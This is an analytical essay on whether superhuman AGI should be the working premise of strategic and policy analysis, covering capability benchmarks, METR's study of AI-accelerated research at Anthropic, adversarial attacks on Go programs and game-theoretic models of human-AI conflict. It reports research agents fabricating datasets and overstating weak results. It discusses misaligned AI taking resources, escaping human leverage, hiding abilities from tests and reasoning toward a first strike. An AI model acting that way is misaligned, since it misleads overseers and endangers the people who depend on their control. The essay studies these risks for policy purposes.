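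A more detailed study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

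The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas much like those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half its model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

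The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, so they were not limited to one model. However, Kirgis and colleagues did not test Astra.

Even METR's figures may overstate how well AI does ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. He attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmark tasks, which tend to be ones a computer can mark. Employees may also give AI tasks that differ in difficulty from METR's, so the two sets of figures do not measure quite the same thing. Still, Naam's evidence is a reason not to assume that an AI with a week-long horizon could replace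 someone for a week.

### Superhuman programs that lose

An AI can be better than every human in normal play and still lose to a person who knows its weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained specifically to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, and did not play Go well in general. Human experts could learn the method and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The method also worked against other strong programs without further training.

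Two years later, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences: training programs on positions from the known attack, training them repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the structure of the neural network. Some stopped already known attacks, but none held up against newly trained opponents. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one. Go programs may have improved since then, so these results don't prove that people can still beat the latest ones.

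A program with such a weakness is not superhuman by Ismail's definition, which allows no game in which a human outperforms the machine, but it would still be superhuman by a definition that compares typical performance. In a conflict, the weakness would matter only if humans could find it in time. Wang and colleagues could train their attacker against KataGo as often as they needed. Humans could study an AGI this way only while they controlled it, though they could also practise on a similar system. The AGI could also look for weaknesses in human institutions.

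### What AI still needs from people

Kirgis and colleagues' agents did poor research without human help, but AI contributes much more when people direct it. A team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

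The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is hard to reconcile with a doubling of the pace of progress. Either they overestimate the benefit, or much of progress depends on things their work can't speed up, such as computing power.

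Human researchers remain in charge of this work. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models to be low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Dependence on human supervision could therefore shrink fairly quickly, at least in AI research.

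Existing AI systems also depend on people for their physical infrastructure. They run on chips from a small number of advanced factories, many of them in Taiwan, and these factories rely on a single Dutch company, ASML, for their most advanced lithography machines. People also build and repair the data centres, the power stations and the lines that connect them.

How far ahead an AI plans also affects how much this dependence would restrain it. If people stopped helping and a tenth of the AI's remaining chips failed at the end of each year, then over ten years it would do about 65 per cent of the work it could have done with all its chips. If its electricity also failed after the first year, it would do only 10 per cent. An AI that planned only for the next month would lose almost nothing in either case. Any estimate of independence, which strongly affects the results of Mohseni's model,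 therefore has to specify a period.

### What the tests leave out

A test can't show how far ahead an AI is once the AI answers nearly every question correctly. An AI slightly better than Astra and one vastly better would both score close to 100 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. The lead over the best humans is therefore hardest to measure where AI is strongest. Persuasion is an exception because opinions can keep shifting, and AI's lead there is a few points.

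Nearly all these tests compare AI systems with one person at a time. Metaculus's team of ten professionals is the closest any of them comes to an institution, and it roughly tied with the bots. A ministry or an army can divide up a problem, check its members' work and draw on secret information.

The tests also do not put an AI in a contest where both sides can use force and keep adapting to each other. Go programs and negotiating agents face opponents, but within fixed rules. We cannot infer from a high score in mathematics whether an AI could hide a plan for months, keep control of a data centre under attack, or recognise when humans were bluffing.

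AI companies may also already have more capable systems than published scores indicate. Anthropic has not released the models behind its recent acceleration, and it finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Governments that relied on public benchmarks would be judging the balance of power from older systems, and Goldstein expects this kind of error to make bargaining fail.

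## Should analysts take superhuman AGI as their working premise?

Assuming superhuman AGI helps analysts find out which protections would fail against a much stronger AI, but the assumption is a poor basis for policy on its own. The main reason to take it seriously is that no known principle limits AI to human ability. But such an AI may never exist, or may arrive only after a long period in which humans could make deals that the assumption rules out.

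### Why progress might continue past human ability

I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed all humans at intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Bostrom's 2014 book adds a comparison of hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors at the time ran at about two billion cycles a second. Computers can also be as large as a warehouse, whereas the skull limits the size of a brain. People with very similar brains differ widely in ability, so fairly small changes to a mind may have large effects. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it is easier to predict where AI development will end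 than when or how it will get there.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI systems would improve themselves rapidly. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that one slow step, such as building chips, can hold back all the others.

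Whether an AI's research ability grows explosively depends on how quickly further improvement gets harder. Suppose an AI takes a year to double its research ability, after which it works twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, and the AI's ability would grow without limit within four years if the pattern continued. But if each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and ten doublings take more than a century.

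METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before, which suggests that faster research is currently outweighing harder problems, at least at one company. One year of data can't show whether this will last. Even if Thorstad is right, an AI could surpass everyone after decades of slow improvement. His argument still matters for predictions of conflict, because a slow change in power leaves more room for a settlement than a sudden one.

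### What developers say they are building

Leading AI companies say they aim to build AI that surpasses human ability. Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era* reports that in June 2025 Meta put Alexandr Wang in charge of a new "Superintelligence Lab", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us". In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, says he thinks developers may soon be able to build an AI smart enough to develop its own successor.

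These aims attract money and talent, but they are weak evidence that the companies will succeed. The companies also have other reasons to announce them. Foundation Capital, an investment firm, writes that the name of Meta's lab helped justify spending and recruit researchers. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to the story that superintelligence is inevitable and only its builders can keep people safe.

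In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence. He thinks that larger language models will not be enough, and that the companies are counting on AI to make the discoveries they can't make themselves. AI agents have done poorly in tests of open-ended research, which fits his view, but the tests show only what those agents could not do at the time.

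Wang has warned that "superintelligence is arriving", but Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he also urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. An analyst can likewise take superhuman AGI as a working premise without assuming that nobody can prevent it.

In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement and lets researchers put off deciding what a system should do. Strategic analysts can make the same mistake. If they assume an AI that is better at everything, they don't have to say whether it would win by hacking, persuasion or weapons, although humans would need different defences against each. Analysts could reply that they are studying AGI as a research goal, not endorsing it, and that companies will pursue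 the goal however vague it is. That is a fair reason to study the topic, but analysts would still need to specify what they assume the AI can do.

### Planning for the stronger opponent

Some people favour the premise even if superhuman AGI is unlikely, because a plan that works against a stronger opponent should also work against a weaker one. This reasoning is correct when the plan guarantees a minimum outcome. If a superhuman AI can do everything a human-level AI can, a plan that guarantees humans 30 units against the superhuman AI also guarantees them at least 30 against the human-level one.

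But many plans work by influencing the AI's choices, and such plans can fail against a weaker AI. In the game of Chicken, a human can drive straight at an AI that foresees this, because its best response is to swerve. An AI without that foresight may also drive straight, causing a crash.

A plan that is safe against both human-level and superhuman AI can also be wasteful. Suppose humans must decide whether to build an AI before they know how powerful it will be. Without AI, humans produce 30 units. With it, the two sides can produce 100 units together, and humans offer the AI half. A human-level AI keeps to this agreement because it would expect only 40 units from war. A superhuman AI takes everything. The table shows what humans get.

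| | The AI would be human-level | The AI would be superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| Build it and make the deal | 50 | 0 |
| Do not build it | 30 | 30 |

An analyst who considers only superhuman AI will recommend not building it. If the AI would have been human-level, humans lose 20 units by following that advice. Let p be the probability that the AI would be superhuman. Building it has an expected value of 50(1 − p), which exceeds the 30 units from not building only if p is below 40 per cent. If defeat meant extinction, valued at −950 instead of 0, the limit would fall to 2 per cent. Planning for the worst case is therefore sensible if that case is likely enough or bad enough, but an analyst has to argue that it is, because the cautious plan's safety in both columns doesn't establish this.

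Analysts can use the premise more modestly as a limiting case, much as physicists study motion without friction. If they assume in Mohseni's model that the AI needs nothing from humans and that humans cannot harm it, they can identify the safeguards that depend on human leverage, because those will fail.

The limiting case doesn't show how well those safeguards work before AI reaches that point. In the example based on Korinek and Suh's equations, a general strike remains a powerful threat until automation is almost complete, but an analyst who looked only at full automation would conclude that strikes are useless.

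### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades while people keep control.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes capability from power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, it uses this distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. A critical 2026 essay, *ai is not normal technology*, replies that the most powerful people may not be the cleverest, but they can hire clever people. An AI could hire both people and other AIs. This is a plausible way to turn capability into power, but the AI would first need money and the freedom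 to spend it, and the premise that it is better at every task doesn't include either.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the right comparison is with humans who have AI tools. In their view, human abilities come more from mastering tools than from biology, so better AI makes people more capable too. The critical essay objects that this counts every improvement in AI as an improvement in humans. It cites chess, where Garry Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a human with a computer could beat the best computer alone. By the essay's account, humans had stopped adding anything to such teams by about 2013.

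Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is right if AI systems stay under human control, but the models of conflict are meant partly to investigate whether they would. Suppose humans contribute 10 units of strength and their AI systems contribute 90, against a hostile AI with 95. The human side is ahead by 100 to 95. If a tenth of its AI systems join the hostile AI, the human side is behind by 91 to 104.

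The claim that some tasks have ceilings near human performance is easier to test. In the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says performance can be limited by computation, as in chess, by the task itself, as in writing, or by knowledge, as in medical research. He thinks most tasks are unlike chess. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) repeat their predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

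The forecasting prediction has held so far, though professional forecasters' lead over the best bots had almost disappeared by spring 2026. The next few competitions should make it clearer whether both sides are approaching a ceiling or AI is about to pull ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute had projected that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027, according to the critical essay, but the institute was already reporting likely parity in July 2026.

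The persuasion results are harder to reconcile with a ceiling, since AI outperformed elite debaters and professional charity canvassers. Donating is against a person's narrow financial interest, but the donors may have been glad to give and had at most £1 to lose, so the result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction without refuting it. AI's advantage came from writing more and replying faster, so persuasion by text may be more like chess than they expected.

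The critical essay also mentions protein structures, which humans had predicted with about 40 per cent accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. The earlier predictions came from research groups with their own software, so people with tools were still far from the best achievable accuracy. However, people also built AlphaFold and decide what to use it for, so it is an example of superhuman capability without any power of its own.

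### Obstacles outside the AI

Besides pointing to ceilings, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main obstacles to AI's impact are external, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In an example from a Jotwell review, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Diffusion can be slow even when the technology is ready. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

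Evidence about adoption is more relevant to wages and trade than to an AI that takes resources without permission, because law firms' reluctance to adopt AI would not stop one that broke into their computers. Such an AI would still need machines and electricity, though, and people could make these harder to access.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a note on Anthropic's September 2026 figures for the automation of its research, Narayanan still expects humans to remain a bottleneck, because essential work is often too hard to specify as a task. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people opportunities to oversee the process. But he warns that AI that improves itself without human involvement could upset the balance of control, and he considers such self-improvement a better target for regulation than the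 amount of computing a company uses.

### Many services or one agent

Even if AI outperforms humans at every task, there may be no single AI that does so. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler describes a world of specialised AI services. One might translate documents, another design chips, and others develop new services. Each would do a limited job with limited resources and then stop. Together, they could outperform humans at everything without sharing a goal.

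Most of the strategic models would then have the wrong players. If a government uses these services to seize another country's land, the conflict is between two groups of people. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the second party in his model is whoever controls it, and alignment measures how much those people care about everyone else. His mathematics still applies, but the remedy might be a constitution or an antitrust law instead of better training for AI.

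The main objection to Drexler is that customers also want agents that can handle long projects without supervision. The agents in Anthropic's Project Deal worked this way. Developers have also built general models, whereas Drexler emphasised specialised systems. But developers usually run a general model as many copies with separate assignments, which is closer to his picture than one agent with a lasting plan would be.

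Whether these copies act as one player depends on whether they can coordinate. Goldstein recalls Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off twenty people if they can't agree to rush him together. He suggests that humans could make it harder for AIs to coordinate by building them with a wide range of designs. Analysts who treat all AIs as one agent would leave out this policy, because a single agent has no others to coordinate with.

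### Can the premise cause conflict?

Assuming that AI will become an enemy can change how people treat it now. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence will make things much worse. The premise may also make conflict between humans and AIs look inevitable, which would give both sides a reason to start one. Goldstein cites research on ethnic conflict suggesting that groups turn to violence when they fear for their existence, and he thinks sudden gains in AI capability could cause the same fear. He adds that political leaders might blame AI for lost jobs and start a conflict as a distraction.

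Game theory supports this worry if peace depends on trust. In one version of Salib and Goldstein's trading game, each side should attack unless it is at least 91 per cent sure that the other will trade. Suppose both sides start out 95 per cent sure, but a widely accepted forecast then lowers the humans' confidence to 85 per cent. The humans should now attack, and an AI that foresees this should attack too, even though neither wanted a war. In a prisoner's dilemma, the forecast would change nothing, because each side would attack whatever it believed about the other.

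Refusing to consider the premise can also be dangerous. People who assume that AI will always be docile may reject a settlement they need or leave themselves without defences. A capable AI could still work out the argument for attacking first, even if analysts never discussed it. Analysts can reduce the risk by saying which conditions lead to war in their models and which would remove the incentive. If both sides are told that war follows when the AI cannot make a binding promise, they have a reason to make promises binding, whereas being told that war with a superhuman AI is inevitable gives them a reason to attack.

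### Which policies depend on the premise?

The premise is ambiguous in policy discussions because it can mean that AI is already superhuman or that it will become so. The table assumes that the AI is misaligned and separates these two cases from one in which AI stays at human level.

| Policy | AI stays human-level | AI is already superhuman | AI is human-level now but will become superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|
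| Pre-emptive attack | Not supported if a settlement can last | Not supported, because it would almost certainly fail | Supported if it would end the danger and no promise can bind the AI |
| AI rights | Supported | Supported only while the AI gains more by trading than by taking | Supported at first, with limits on what AIs may own |
| Deals with AIs | Supported | Supported only if the AI still needs humans or something enforces the deal | Supported, and best made early |
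| Capability caps | Supported, to preserve the balance of power | Too late | Strongly supported |
| Control of computing | Supported | Supported only if the AI cannot take over the supply | Strongly supported |

The case for a pre-emptive attack on AI rests on the expectation that AI will go from human-level to superhuman. The attack has little support if AI stays human-level or is already superhuman. Anyone who proposes one must show that AI is weak enough to defeat now, that it will soon be too strong, and that winning would prevent another developer from building the same thing. Deciding not to build a dangerous AI requires less justification because it doesn't depend on winning a war.

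AI rights work best while courts are stronger than the AIs that use them, but those rights may also shorten that period. An AI allowed to own property could buy data centres and robots, and so come to depend less on people. Salib and Goldstein's other limits, such as withholding the right to self-improvement, don't prevent this. Humans could let AIs own money and computing time but not power stations or chip factories. However, this would make trade less valuable to the AIs and weaken their reason to keep the peace.

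Deals should come early because, as Mohseni points out, the terms of a binding commitment must themselves be bargained over. Humans can ask for more while they can still stop the AI's development. Suppose they could get a permanent 30 units now or 5 units in two years. If they waited for better evidence about the AI's strength, they would get 25 fewer units, even if the later agreement was just as enforceable.

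People with quite different premises support capability caps. Goldstein would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and would rule out recursive self-improvement. Narayanan, who doesn't expect superintelligence, also wants regulation to focus on self-improvement without human involvement. Some politicians, including Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari (quoted in Common Dreams), want a complete ban on superintelligence. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that restrictions could deprive people of new vaccines and better protection against other disasters. How much people would lose therefore depends on whether a cap stops only autonomous self-improvement or AI research more generally.

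Controlling computing gives humans leverage under both premises, as long as AI can't take over the supply. Mohseni recommends preserving humans' ability to harm AI's interests for a similar reason, since this is their only leverage once AI no longer needs them. But computing controls have a disadvantage if AI is a normal technology. Narayanan argues that many defences against superintelligence concentrate power in companies and governments, and that restricting access to AI makes the eventual shocks more sudden. He prefers resilience, which includes protecting the free press and other foundations of democracy.

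Some of these measures are compatible. A government could license the largest data centres and also help hospitals keep working without AI. But it can't give a few companies exclusive control of advanced AI and also spread that control widely, so it has to judge whether misuse by those companies is a greater danger than losing control of an AI that anybody can run.

### Three ways to use the premise

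Analysts could treat superhuman AGI as the only case they consider. This keeps a model simple and prevents them from relying on leverage that may disappear. The approach suits decisions that humans can't reverse, such as releasing an AI they couldn't switch off. But analysts who used it to choose between contracts with today's AI agents would reject arrangements that work now.

Analysts could also treat superhuman AGI as one scenario among several. In the earlier example with 100 units, if the probability of a superhuman AI is 40 per cent, the expected value for humans is 30 units whether or not they build the AI. If a perfect test showed in advance which AI they would get, they would make the deal with a human-level AI and decline to build a superhuman one, for an expected value of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42. The test would be worth 12 units. A test that missed half of superhuman AIs, perhaps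 because they hid their abilities, would be worth only 6. An analyst who considered only one scenario would assign no value to either test.

This approach needs probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in an essay listed in *At a glance*, that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Analysts can partly avoid the problem by calculating the probability at which the best choice changes. A government may not know whether the risk is 5 or 15 per cent, but it doesn't need to if it would make the same choice at both.

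Analysts also have to keep the scenarios separate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong about AI, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. If AI will become either an ordinary tool or a superhuman agent, a plan for something in between may suit neither. For example, a treaty designed for a moderately powerful AI wouldn't work if AI is a tool, which can't sign treaties, or if AI is powerful enough to ignore it.

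Analysts learn most by treating superhuman AGI as the end of a path along which capability, independence and leverage change separately. In Mohseni's numerical illustration of one such path, the AI's bargaining power grows as it develops. Without alignment, this makes the relationship stop being good for humans while the AI still needs people enough for a mutually beneficial deal to be possible. A government that tracked only how much the AI needed people would therefore notice the problem too late.

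The order of events can change which policy is best. If AI becomes superhuman at research while people still run the chip factories and power stations, control of those facilities gives humans leverage when they most need it. If companies automate the facilities first, using AI that is good at routine work but no better than people at planning, humans lose that leverage before a dangerous AI exists. To prevent this, a government might want to keep people in essential jobs even if machines were cheaper. Both paths end with an AI that is better than people at everything and doesn't need them, so an analyst who starts by assuming such an AI would miss the difference.

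This approach requires more assumptions about the order and speed of change, and nobody has measured most of the quantities in Mohseni's model. Narayanan and Kapoor question whether people can usefully look that far ahead, comparing it to trying to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. But analysts can describe the stages of a path without predicting when each will occur. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents cross important capability thresholds. Governments could combine its results with figures on how many essential facilities could run for a year without human workers, and reconsider their policies when either changed.
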